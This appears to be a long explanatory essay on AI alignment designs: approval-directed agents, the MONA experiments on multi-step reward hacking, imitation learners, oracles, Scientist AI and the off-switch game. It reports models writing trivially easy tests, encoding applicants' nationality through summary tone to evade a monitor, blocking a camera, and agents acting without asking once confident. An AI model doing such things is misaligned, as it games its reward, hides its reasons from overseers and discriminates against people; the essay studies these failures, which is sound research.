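In both of these arguments, designers write Arthur's decision procedure themselves. In 2014 Christiano also considered designers searching for Arthur instead, by trying out many possible agents, measuring how intelligently each behaves, and keeping the best without looking inside. He thought such a search could eventually find an agent as intelligent as a person but would give designers only crude control over how the agent used its intelligence. They could select for some kind of goal-directed behavior, but he expected approval-directed behavior to be hard to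 select for.

Tests in which agents cannot tamper with their ratings may not distinguish an agent that simply takes the action Hugh would rate highest from one that has high ratings as its goal. Outside the tests, the second agent has a reason to take control of whatever produces the ratings. Christiano noted that people who use such a search to build an agent with a particular goal face similar problems.

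He later added a note to this part of the essay saying he no longer agreed with its conclusions. He now thought people could probably build approval-directed agents with a powerful black-box search, or with stochastic gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains neural networks. His priority was now to make this work or to understand exactly what prevented it. He gave no argument in the note for his change of mind, but promised a clear account of the work by the end of 2016.

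Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, gave a reason for optimism. An agent needs a very specific policy to pursue instrumental subgoals, because its actions have to work together to gain resources or keep it running. Turner argued that maximizing a signal reliably produces such policies and that they are otherwise extremely unlikely. Arthur uses a trained predictor of approval to choose each action, and nobody selected its policy for the total approval it collects. If the predictor is slightly wrong, Arthur should therefore do its job worse without working against Hugh.

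A critic replied that Arthur still has to learn what Hugh is like and what it means for Hugh to consider something at length, so it wasn't obvious that the design was much more robust. Turner answered that his claim was about how badly the system fails, and that these difficulties might only make it perform worse. He was tentative about this view because he had only started to read the literature.

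Turner's argument is strongest for multi-step plans. Within a single step, Arthur still maximizes expected approval, so it can pick a disastrous action that it wrongly expects Hugh to like. The argument also assumes that developers train a predictor and then use it to choose actions. If they instead train the agent's behavior directly by rewarding highly rated actions, they select its policy to maximize a signal, though that signal covers only the current step.

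Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examined one such design, approval-based amplification. As in Christiano's bootstrapping, the model helps the person who rates it. If developers instead trained the model to imitate the assisted person, the ideal result would amount to a vast tree of people consulting each other. When developers train on approval, the tree also contains models, each trained to win approval from the people and models below it. Hubinger thought it would be quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree has good aims, because the models might game the approval signal.

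The training also directly rewards a model for fooling the person who rates it. Hubinger suggested that this could make the model more likely to hide facts during an inspection or to make its workings harder to read. But a rating is a reward for a single step, so developers can combine it with checks that the model is myopic. A model might also learn more from approval than from imitation, since people usually find it easier to recognize a good idea than to produce one. But they may approve of convincing but worthless ideas, and sometimes they will take a long time to find out.

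One possible remedy is to have people rate an answer by how close it is to what they would have done before seeing it. The model then can't get a higher rating by persuading them, but the method becomes a kind of imitation. Hubinger was reasoning about what these methods would lead to with unlimited training, and had no experimental evidence.

### Approval as a training method

The closest experimental test came in 2025, when Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Shah was the senior author. They described Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea, which they had made precise and testable.

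MONA reinforces an action only for its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, while ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the rewards that follow. To train a neural network this way, Farquhar and colleagues let it act through an episode, split the record into single steps, and add the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included. They then train the network on each step as if it were a complete episode. A high reward at the second step therefore doesn't reinforce the action taken at the first.

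This matters for what the researchers call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high total reward from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps working together. For example, an agent might disable Hugh's monitor to collect better ratings later. Hugh doesn't have to foresee the later steps to prevent this, as long as he sees no use in the first.

The experiments use three environments. In the two with language models, both methods receive the same rewards, so any difference comes from whether later rewards affect earlier steps.

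#### Writing tests and then code

In the first environment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash receives a programming problem and writes ten tests for a solution. It then writes a program, and its reward depends mainly on how many of its own tests the program passes. Another copy of the model rates the tests for validity and correctness but doesn't check whether they cover the whole problem.

The multi-step hack is to write correct tests that are too easy. If the problem is to decide whether a triangle is isosceles, for instance, the model could choose ten isosceles triangles. A program that always answers "True" would then pass every test.

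Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write overly simple tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did better on the withheld tests. This pattern held on average over ten runs of each method. Both models tried the hack during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced it.

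The starting point was rather artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for training to improve it, the researchers told it that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They later reported that in early versions of this environment the model seldom tried to hack, and both methods produced safe behavior. The experiment shows that MONA can prevent a hack that ordinary training would reinforce, but not how often ordinary training would find one.

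#### Judging loan applications

In the second environment, the model reads an invented loan application and summarizes it without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then accepts or rejects the loan using only the summary. Another language model acts as a monitor and penalizes any reference to nationality in the summary. The model earns 1 if its decision matches the "correct" answer in the data and −1 if it doesn't.

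The researchers deliberately biased the data. Whether the applicant earns more than he or she spends gives the correct answer 70% of the time, while nationality gives it every time. A model that ignores nationality can therefore earn at most

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

per application on average. To earn more, it has to pass on the nationality in a form that the monitor misses.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did this through the tone of its summaries. The researchers compared its summaries for two teachers, one Welsh and one English, who were otherwise identical, each earning $61,468 a year and spending $61,113. The model described the Welsh teacher as having a very low ratio of debt to income, but warned that the English teacher had very little money left over and that this needed careful consideration. The monitor imposed almost no penalties. When the researchers changed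 only the nationalities, the model's score fell sharply, which shows that its decisions depended on nationality.

The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made no difference. As intended, it did not get the extra reward that the other model got from discrimination, but a developer who looked only at the measured reward would think it was the worse model.

The researchers first thought the model had learned to hide nationality to avoid the penalty. About three months later, they reported that they had accidentally reversed the sign in one run, so the model earned a reward for mentioning nationality. The results were almost the same. They now suspect that the model's earlier safety training had made it less likely to mention nationality openly, so a hidden code was easier to learn. The finding doesn't affect the comparison between the two methods, but it means a model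 can hide its reasons even if nobody penalizes it for revealing them.

#### Pushing boxes past a camera

The third environment is a small grid, usually four squares by four, with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every move. The designers want it to push in only one box. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The agent can hack this by blocking the camera's view with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole, which earns nearly 2 instead of nearly 1.

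Farquhar and colleagues varied how many moves ahead the agent could optimize. With MONA, it optimized only one move and learned to push in a single box. As they extended the horizon, the agent increasingly learned to block the camera. When blocking the view took two or three boxes, the agent could plan further ahead before it began to hack. A designer could in theory choose a horizon just short of the shortest hack, but nobody would know how long that hack was.

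The overseer's approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly in the intended way. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent performed worse. With large errors, it needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, though it could still do so without hacking if they chose the horizon well. With no approval at all, it also needed a longer horizon, but it avoided the hack better than with very inaccurate approval.

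They also trained neural networks on this task. In two out of three ordinary runs, the network learned to hack. In another experiment, they started MONA with a network that always hacked, and the network unlearned the hack about as quickly as a new one learned the task. So MONA can both keep an agent from discovering a hack and remove one that the agent already uses.

### What the method costs

In all three environments, the MONA agent earned less measured reward than the hacking agent, almost inevitably, because it doesn't try to maximize the total. Whether it also does less useful work depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval perfectly reflects the value of each action under the best possible policy, the agent will act optimally. If the approval reflects how well some expert would do after the action, the agent will earn at least as much reward as the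 expert. It can therefore do better than it would by imitating the expert, but only by one step of planning at a time.

A defender of MONA argued that developers could benefit from it even if they never notice the hacks it prevents. In one example, a coding agent learns through ordinary training to leave out error checks because its programs run faster without them. The programs later fail, and the developers conclude that nobody can anticipate everything. With MONA, the agent wouldn't learn this trick, and the developers would get better programs without knowing why. That would make MONA commercially attractive, but only where an overseer's foresight is good enough for the agent to do the rest of its work well.

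### Failures that remain

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming environment, the model could still write a program that recognizes its test inputs and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. The model could also mislead the overseer about its current action.

Flattery by chatbots is a common, mild version of the problem with the copies of Hugh and their dials. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of single replies, which the MONA team has said is already close to its own method. Such chatbots sometimes tell users what they want to hear, because agreeing with users can earn better ratings than correcting them. Flattery doesn't require planning or superhuman intelligence.

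The designers decide where one step ends and the next begins, and a complete hack can fit inside a long enough step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough that the overseer can judge them accurately and the agent cannot do unacceptable harm within one. They acknowledge that this may severely limit a strongly superhuman system, and that nobody knows how small the steps would have to be.

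The method also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't carry out a long hack. It stops reinforcement learning from rewarding the hack, but a model may have acquired undesired aims earlier in its training. The model could also find the first part of a hack by accident because that part looks good in the short term. The researchers did not examine the trained networks for internal goals, so they did not answer Christiano's question about how an agent makes its predictions.

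### Where the approval comes from

Farquhar and colleagues tested their rule against basing approval on outcomes with a variation on the loan experiment. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, let it decide on the loan, and used the resulting reward as approval in place of an overseer's judgment. The model being trained still optimized only one step, but it again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because this helped the fixed copy make more "correct" decisions.

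They arrange the possible sources of approval roughly from safest to least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task himself and approves of actions that would help him.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on.
3. The overseer asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation or in reality and uses the result.
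5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation, and the overseer uses the result.
6. The agent finishes the task in reality, and the overseer uses the final reward, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

A better predictor can therefore make the system less safe. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the summary without knowing why the traders predicted this. This is a problem for Christiano's plan to strengthen the overseer with AI assistants, which works only if the assistants tell the overseer what they have noticed and don't just provide a number.

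In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, began to test different sources of approval in the camera environment. He repackaged the published code and added versions in which the overseer's approval contains random errors, is systematically wrong, or comes from a model that has learned to judge actions. The learned overseer combines two models, one that predicts how likely an action is to belong to the intended behavior and one that predicts how likely it is to belong to the hack. Its approval is the difference between the two predictions.

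| Training | Intended behavior | Reward hacking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 7.7% | 91.5% | 0.8% |
| MONA with exact approval | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 11.9% | 0.0% | 88.1% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm its published result without repeating the training. Only the last row comes from a new experiment. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two. With learned approval, the agent never hacked, but it usually didn't do the task either.

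Heath attributes this to too little training, which seems likely. The run in the last row had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments used about a million. The absence of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that seldom pushes one box into the hole is unlikely to have learned to block the camera and push in two.

One of the learned overseer's two models had also learned from examples of the hack, an advantage that MONA is meant to do without. A harder test would use an overseer that had never seen the hack, and train the agent long enough to exploit the overseer's mistakes. Dai's objection is about agents that optimize this hard, and Heath's short runs don't show how such agents would behave.

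## Imitation learners and oracles that ignore their own influence

An imitation learner predicts what a demonstrator would do in its place and then does that. If the demonstrator would choose one action 70% of the time and another 30%, the imitator ideally chooses them at the same rates. Dai thought this design less risky than an approval-directed agent.

Shah had used imitation learning as an example in his essay on whether people would build goal-directed AI. He wanted to show that a system can act in the world, and so be an agent, without being goal-directed, but Dai wasn't convinced.

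### Copying someone who has a goal

Suppose the demonstrator is pursuing a goal. In a familiar situation, the imitator can repeat what she did last time. In a new situation, Dai didn't see how it could predict her actions without doing the same sort of reasoning, which would make it goal-directed too. If it can't handle new situations, it is more like a tool than an agent.

Shah replied that people are only partly goal-directed, so a copy of a person would be too. He thought this possibility, which Dai had raised himself, was enough to justify his claim. But being only partly goal-directed doesn't make a machine very reassuring. Another commenter pointed out that a machine that mimicked Hitler would presumably try to take over the world.

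Shah also had an intuition that an assistant that takes its goals from him is not really directed at goal X if it drops X for goal Y when he does. It would have no reason to keep X unchanged, for instance. He conceded that "goal-directed" might be the wrong word for what such an assistant lacks.

A reader then asked whether Shah meant the trained network by itself or a system that keeps learning from the person. He meant the second.

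### A resource the demonstrator never met

Suppose Nora runs the computers of a small medical laboratory, and an assistant has learned her job from years of her decisions. A company offers the laboratory a year's free use of a huge data center. None of the decisions the assistant learned from involved an offer like this.

An agent that wanted to finish as many calculations as possible would accept. Shah expected an imitator to acquire resources in the ways it had seen the person do so. It would take a new kind of resource only if it was confident that she would, and otherwise it might watch or ask her to learn more. So the assistant copies Nora's instrumental subgoals, such as buying spare machines before a busy month, but adds none of its own.

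This depends on the assistant noticing that it is unsure. Shah admitted that imitation learning as people then practiced it would just extrapolate, and the assistant might act in a way Nora never would. It might take the data center, leave it alone, or burn it down so nobody else could have it.

Suppose Nora decides to shrink the laboratory. An assistant that keeps learning from her sees her turn down new machines and starts turning them down too. A frozen network that learned from her during the years when the laboratory was growing will probably keep expanding it, unless the network also learned how she decides when to grow and when to shrink. It can end up with a fixed aim that nobody intended.

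Greater ability is less worrying, even in the frozen network. A much more capable Nora would get more of what she wants, while a more capable imitator would only get better at predicting the Nora it learned from. For example, it might work out from her old emails about patient privacy that she would refuse the data center, and refuse it too.

### Human limits and human faults

The same limit makes imitation less useful. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it copies. The paper proposes predicting what people would do under conditions that haven't occurred yet. Those conditions could include people more capable than any the model has seen. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes a cautious agent that learns from rewards and asks a mentor for help less and less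 often. The agent's main attraction over an imitator is that it might do much better than the mentor, but apart from a toy example, the argument for this is informal.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubts that systems built on language models will stay within human limits. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that a language model learns to continue text by a vast range of people, so it can draw on more knowledge than any one person has. Developers can also give it tools and run millions of copies that exchange information quickly.

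Another worry is that imitation learners may copy unwanted human behavior. People protect themselves, seek power and sometimes lie, and a prompt can lead a model to imitate a kind of person its developers never wanted it to imitate. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that copied human drives could explain why some models have broken safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though this doesn't help with the user's task. That is still a hypothesis. Developers also train such models with rewards, so it is hard to know how much of this behavior comes from imitation.

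Michael Cohen, who co-wrote Bengio's paper, has defended imitation elsewhere. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, he and Marcus Hutter argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction, because nobody has ever gained total control over humanity and a machine that did so would be imitating people very poorly.

Cohen and Hutter also answer an argument of Yudkowsky's that takes Dai's worry further. An imitator that predicts people who plan must have some ability to plan, and the part that plans might discover that gaining control over people is the best way to reach its ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator only has to plan as people do, competently but a bit lazily. And a plan has no effect until something carries it out. If the imitator works out how Nora would order forty computers, it uses the plan to predict her next email. That doesn't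 mean the planning part can pursue ends of its own.

Another worry is that an imitator might mistakenly learn "do this as well as possible" because it is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would." Cohen and Hutter answer that the data would count against the simpler rule. Nora's records show her working hard to finish calculations, but never seizing a data center to finish one early.

These replies are convincing for an accurate copy of one person doing one person's job, but less so for the systems that worry Bengio. A million fast copies might each behave much as a person would and together do something no person has ever been able to do. The argument also covers only extinction, not harms such as fraud, which people commit often enough for a good imitator to learn.

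### A guarantee for an imitator that asks

Shah's reply to Dai relied on an imitator that asks when it is unsure. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe one and prove several things about it. The imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. Whenever she acts, the models that thought her action likely gain weight. At every step the imitator does the following:

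1. Keep the models with the most weight. A number α sets how far down the list it goes.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of these models gives it.
3. Take each action with that probability, and use whatever probability is left over to let the demonstrator decide.

Suppose three models of Nora remain when the offer of the data center arrives.

| Model of Nora | Accept | Decline |
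|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The assistant accepts with probability 0.2, declines with probability 0.3, and asks Nora with probability 0.5. If all three models agreed, it wouldn't ask her.

The proofs assume that one model on the list is exactly right. If that model's starting weight is w, it stays among those the imitator considers, at every step, with probability at least

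1 − α/w.

With w at one in a million and α at one in a billion, this comes to 99.9%. As long as the right model stays in, the imitator's choices converge to the demonstrator's. The chance that it asks for help also falls toward zero over time. A disaster that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remains unlikely with the imitator in charge. Unlike earlier proofs about imitation, this one doesn't require that the learner can start again after a mistake, as a driver could if given a new car after every crash.

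Cohen and colleagues also ran a small simulation of a travel agency with three clients who quit if it becomes clear that their restaurant recommendations don't match their tastes. The imitator began with about half a million models of the employee who chooses the restaurants. Over 20 runs, it asked her an average of about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the requests, and no client quit. The theorem's limit on asking is far looser. With the same settings and equal starting weights, it would allow the imitator to ask at about 2 × 10⁵⁰ steps.

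The assumptions are demanding too. One is that some model on the list matches the demonstrator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues admit that in many settings none will. The designers must also set α well below w, and they can only estimate w. The result about disasters also requires the world to respond to an action the same way whoever takes it, so it doesn't apply if Nora's suppliers treat the assistant's emails differently from hers.

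When Cohen presented the proof on the Alignment Forum, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano replied with a hard case in which many false models predict a person correctly almost all the time but make a catastrophic prediction at some crucial decision. If their mistakes are arranged so that each question exposes only one model, the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/w, and w would be tiny for an exact model of a human being.

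Cohen thought the case was unrealistic because almost any early observation rules out a large share of the false models, so the true one gains weight quickly. After that, its weight matters mainly in comparison with the treacherous models. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule that needs few questions if the treacherous models don't greatly outweigh the true one. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for a person whose behavior involves no chance, but he saw a significant probability that the treacherous models enormously outweigh the true one. He also expected efficient learning methods to run one model most of the time, so consulting a whole list could make the imitator require much more computation.

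### Two designs that leave the acting to people

Byrnes proposed two more models without goals in the comments on *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*. One is an oracle, a system that only answers questions. It searches its model of the world for a fixed number of steps and gives its best guess, without considering the effects of its answer. Byrnes argued that it could never deceive or manipulate anyone, because both require predicting how the listener will react. An oracle that tried to make its user's beliefs more accurate would have to predict the user's reaction, and might tell a small lie if the user would otherwise misunderstand something important.

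Byrnes had some ideas about how to build such an oracle but considered this an open question. The design also doesn't prevent users from asking how to manipulate people. If someone asks which speech would win over a group of voters, an oracle that ignores the effects of its own answer still has to predict how the voters would react to the speech.

His other proposal replaces the oracle with a world model, which engineers take out of an advanced AI system and let people browse. A reader who looks up Alzheimer's disease finds it explained in terms of three other concepts, each with its own entry. She can also enter a hypothetical event, such as the start of a political movement against squirrels, and see how the journalists and politicians in the model respond. Nothing in the system chooses an action, although readers will use what they find to make plans. But Byrnes imagined a world model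 that people could read easily, and nobody can read a large neural network that way.

Another commenter suggested systems that prove or disprove statements by logic. Shah agreed, but pointed out that one could easily turn such a system into an agent by asking which action would maximize some function and then carrying out the answer.

### Predictions that make themselves true

An oracle that only answers questions can still affect the world, because people act on its answers. Suppose it publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it publishes 40%, depositors are uneasy but mostly stay, and the chance of failure really is 40%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw, and the chance is 99%. Either forecast would be correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle should publish.

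Some accuracy scores would even favor the forecast that ruins the bank. If the oracle's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the result (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise), the penalty averages 0.24 for the first forecast and about 0.01 for the second. An oracle that planned to minimize this penalty would ruin the bank because the result would then be easier to predict.

Byrnes's oracle wouldn't make that calculation. It might estimate that the bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody hears the forecast, and answer 10%. This loses some accuracy, since the answer could make depositors nervous and raise the chance to 15%, but the oracle didn't choose the answer for its effect.

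Developers could bring the problem back through training. If they keep retraining the oracle on what happens after its forecasts, any failures that its pessimistic forecasts cause will enter the training data as evidence that such forecasts are accurate. This can happen even if the oracle does not plan ahead.

Bengio and colleagues propose training the system on a fixed dataset, so that its answers cannot affect the data it learns from. They would also ask it for the probability of an event given that someone deletes its answer unread. A second copy of the system could then judge whether publishing the answer would do harm.

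The assumption mustn't contradict what the system already knows. The probability of Y given X is

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X),

and if X is impossible, this is zero divided by zero. Any answer would then satisfy the training objective, and a hidden goal could influence which one the system gives. Bengio and colleagues would therefore reject questions whose assumptions are impossible or extremely improbable.

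### Bengio's Scientist AI

These safeguards belong to a design that Bengio and colleagues call Scientist AI. One part generates theories that explain the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. The other uses the weighted theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. It keeps no memory between questions, so it should give the same answer to the same question every time.

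Unlike an imitator, Scientist AI is supposed to distinguish what is true from what people say. If the data contain the sentence "AI will never surpass humans," an imitator learns that people write such things. Scientist AI treats the fact that someone wrote the sentence as an observation, whose possible causes include the sentence being true and the writer's motives.

It could also help with research by suggesting experiments that are likely to settle which theory is right, and people would carry them out. Bengio and colleagues think this could do much of the work that others want to give to goal-directed agents.

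They give several reasons why goals should not arise inside the system. Training changes it to fit fixed data and never rewards it for affecting the world. A theory with a hidden goal also needs a longer description, and each extra bit halves its starting weight, so ten extra bits reduce the weight by a factor of 1,024. Planning a takeover would also use computation that the system needs for accurate predictions.

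That argument works well against an honest theory with a hidden goal added on, but a dangerous theory need not take that form. In the discussion of Cohen's proof, Christiano argued that the simplest program that predicts well may itself reason about which parts of reality deserve its attention. Some goal-directed reasoning could then be part of the program because it improves the predictions.

Cohen and Hutter answer a similar argument by reasoning that the part that directs attention only has evidence of its choices affecting a calculation. A model of the world in which those choices also affect events outside the computer is more complicated and predicts nothing better, so this part is unlikely to adopt it. If they are right, it may have a goal, but that goal will not extend beyond the calculation. Their argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a system powerful enough for the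 question to matter.

Another difficulty is that real training only approximates the ideal. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to looking for every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. The system may never find the best theory, although more computing power reduces that risk. They also want to start by adapting existing language models and train a system from scratch later. The early versions would therefore build on models that imitate people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

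By July 2026 LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, and its collaborators had developed part of the plan into a formal argument. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) covers the component that makes predictions, which learns from statements labeled as either established facts or people's claims. It argues that such a predictor can honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent itself, and that the conditions that make it accurate also penalize coordinated deception.

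The argument covers only goals that arise inside the predictor, and someone could still make the predictor part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues themselves want to pair it with agents, as a guardrail. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch and the predictor forecasts the consequences. If the estimated risk of harm is too high, the system blocks the patch.

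An agent that can keep proposing patches until one passes is in effect searching for the predictor's mistakes, much as Arthur's search could find an action that Hugh misjudges. Bengio and colleagues would make the guardrail stricter wherever the predictor's estimate is uncertain. That helps only with mistakes in estimates that the predictor rates as uncertain, and they don't claim that the guardrail would be completely safe against an agent that hides its goals.

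## Narrow value learners: limited goals, uncertain goals and human norms

A narrow value learner works out something a person wants and helps bring it about, whereas an imitation learner copies what the person does and an oracle leaves the acting to people. This is close to having a goal, but supporters hope the goal is too limited to do much harm. Shah and Christiano both used the term, in slightly different senses.

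### Two meanings of "narrow"

Shah's *What is narrow value learning?* defines a narrow value learner by its behavior, as a system that does what people want within a limited domain but isn't expected to cope with circumstances unlike those it learned from. The domain can be tiny, such as learning which food someone likes, or very large, such as working out someone's life goals and helping them reach those goals. Narrowness is a matter of degree, since a system that behaved well in every possible situation would be close to ambitious value learning.

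On this definition, the system doesn't have to represent anyone's preferences. Imitation learning is the simplest case. Shah also included systems that learn from a person's feedback on their behavior. Such a system can outperform the person, because people can often recognize a good performance that they couldn't give themselves.

Christiano defines narrow value learners by what they learn, which is a person's intermediate aims rather than her ultimate values. Nora, who runs the laboratory's computers, wants this week's backups to finish, the server room to be clean, and her machines to stay under her control. She wants these as means to something else, perhaps better medicine or a quiet life, but a narrow value learner in this sense doesn't try to find out what.

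A commenter on Shah's essay noticed that imitators and approval-directed agents seem to be narrow value learners under Shah's definition but not under Christiano's. Shah answered that he had overloaded the term on purpose. He thought the two definitions described the same thing, because an imitator or approval-directed agent would have to learn the person's intermediate aims to work well in a domain.

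That may be right for very good imitators, but the difference matters for safety. If people know only that a system works in a limited domain, they know where they can trust it but not what it will do elsewhere. A program that has learned to run Nora's backups in ordinary weeks might do anything during a flood. In Christiano's version, the aims the system is supposed to learn include Nora's desire to stay in control, which she still has during a flood.

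Much of the research that Shah had in mind uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behavior the reward she seems to be pursuing. Another commenter explained how this can differ from copying. Suppose Nora fixes half of all faults by restarting a machine and the other half by a complicated rewiring that the assistant can't predict in detail. An assistant that copies her will restart the machine half the time and get the rewiring wrong the other half, whereas one that infers her reward will conclude that restarting must be acceptable, since she does it so often, and will always do that.

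### From a clean room to a locked door

An ambitious value learner might conclude that it knows what Nora ultimately values and could provide more of it by running the laboratory itself. It would calculate that she would be better off in the end, even though she would object now. A system that has learned only her intermediate aims cannot make that calculation. One of those aims is that her machines obey her, and a machine that took over would defeat that aim immediately, whatever it achieved later.

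In this argument, instrumental drives benefit people. Staying in control is useful for almost anything Nora might want, so she wants it. A system that learns her aims will learn this one too, without needing to know what she wants control for.

But it is hard to say where intermediate aims stop. Christiano illustrated this with a machine choosing a move in chess. He might have a preference about the move (castling looks best), about what it leads to (he doesn't want to lose the bishop) or about the result of the game. Beyond that, he might want people to respect his research team, and beyond that to live a fulfilling life. At the other end of the scale, he could have preferences about single steps in the machine's thinking. Christiano didn't know where on this scale mistakes become dangerous, or where learning stops being feasible.

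Even a fairly modest goal can produce subgoals. A chess program's goal is limited to the board, but the program still gathers material, protects its king and restricts its opponent, because these help it win from almost any position. It leaves its power supply alone only because none of its possible moves can affect it. Shah made a similar point about a pocket calculator. If it really maximized correct answers, it would have a reason to build armor against hammers, but nobody worries about this because a calculator can't build armor.

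Part of the apparent safety of narrow systems comes from what they cannot do. A cleaning robot that aims to keep a room clean and can lock doors has a reason to lock people out, because people bring in dirt. If it also has a bank account and an email address, the same aim supports more ambitious plans, because the robot can act in a wider domain.

In Christiano's version, the robot should have learned Nora's other aims too. She wants to be able to enter her own server room, which is a reason not to lock the door. A robot that had learned only "clean room" would have no such reason. The design therefore depends on learning enough of Nora's aims, which is awkward for an approach meant to avoid a complete account of human values. It can probably tolerate many gaps as long as the robot has learned that Nora wants to stay in control, because she can then step in and correct the others.

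### A goal the machine does not know

Designers can also have a machine pursue a person's whole goal while leaving it uncertain what that goal is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game between a human and a robot. The human's reward function determines both players' rewards, but only the human knows it at the start. The robot has to learn it from her while it helps.

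In the older form of inverse reinforcement learning, the robot watches a person who behaves as she would if she were alone. The paper proves that she can do better. If Nora knows that the robot is learning from her, she may repair a fault slowly and in an unusual order to show the robot what matters to her. The robot may also ask questions or try things to see how she reacts.

*AI safety without goal-directed behavior* placed such systems between goal-directed and not. In the discussion below Shah's post, Byrnes asked how anyone could be sure that the machine's goal was really "the human gets what they want" and not a proxy that differs from it in unfamiliar situations. Shah thought this a reasonable criticism, since what the machine learns depends on how it infers preferences from behavior. If it infers them inaccurately, which he considered quite likely, it will learn some other goal, and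 the result could be catastrophic.

### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for building machines that are uncertain about their goals is in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). A robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't certain what that is. When it considers an action, it has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight; it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or it can switch itself off.

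Suppose Nora's assistant is thinking of deleting some old files. If she would want them gone, deleting them is worth 10 to her. If she still needs them, it is worth −10. Switching the assistant off is worth 0. Let p be the probability, in the assistant's estimate, that she would want the files gone. Acting at once is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

on average. If Nora never makes mistakes, she will stop every bad deletion and allow every good one, so asking her is worth 10p. At p = 0.6, acting yields 2 and asking yields 6. The assistant doesn't need any built-in respect for the off switch. It leaves the switch alone because a Nora who can use it makes the result better by the assistant's own standard.

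Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human is perfectly rational, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. This is because the human's answer gives the robot free and reliable information, which can't make a decision worse on average.

The value of waiting depends on Nora's decision reflecting what she wants. If the assistant treated her as a part of the environment that switches it off at random, waiting would only reduce the expected value of its best option. At p = 0.6, if a coin toss replaced Nora's decision, waiting would be worth 1 and acting 2.

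People do make mistakes, though. If Nora gives the wrong answer a fraction e of the time, whichever answer is right, asking her is worth

(1 − e) × 10p − e × 10(1 − p) = 10(p − e).

| Probability that deleting is right | Act at once | Ask a perfect Nora | Ask a Nora who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

At 0.6 confidence, the assistant still asks, because asking yields 5 and acting yields 2. At 0.95, acting yields 9 and asking yields 8.5, so it goes ahead without her. The two options are equal at 0.9. In this example, the assistant stops deferring when it becomes more confident in its plan than it is in her judgment.

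Sometimes people would want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't. But a car that badly overestimated its own competence would reason the same way about adults.

The flat error rate of 10% is harsher than the one in their paper. They assume that people err mostly when little is at stake. The human lets an action worth U proceed with probability

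1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If Nora errs 10% of the time when the stakes are 10, the formula makes her err only once in 82 times when they are 20, and the assistant then defers until it is nearly 99% sure. This is plausible for a decision such as whether to sell a house. It is less plausible for a plan whose harm is large but hard to see, and those are the plans for which people would most need the switch.

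The assistant also has more reason to ask when a mistake would do much more harm than the right action would do good. If the loss from wrongly deleting the files is 1,000 instead of 10, then at p = 0.95 acting is worth −40.5, while asking the fallible Nora is worth about 3.6. The assistant keeps asking until it is about 99.9% sure, provided it knows the loss would be so large.

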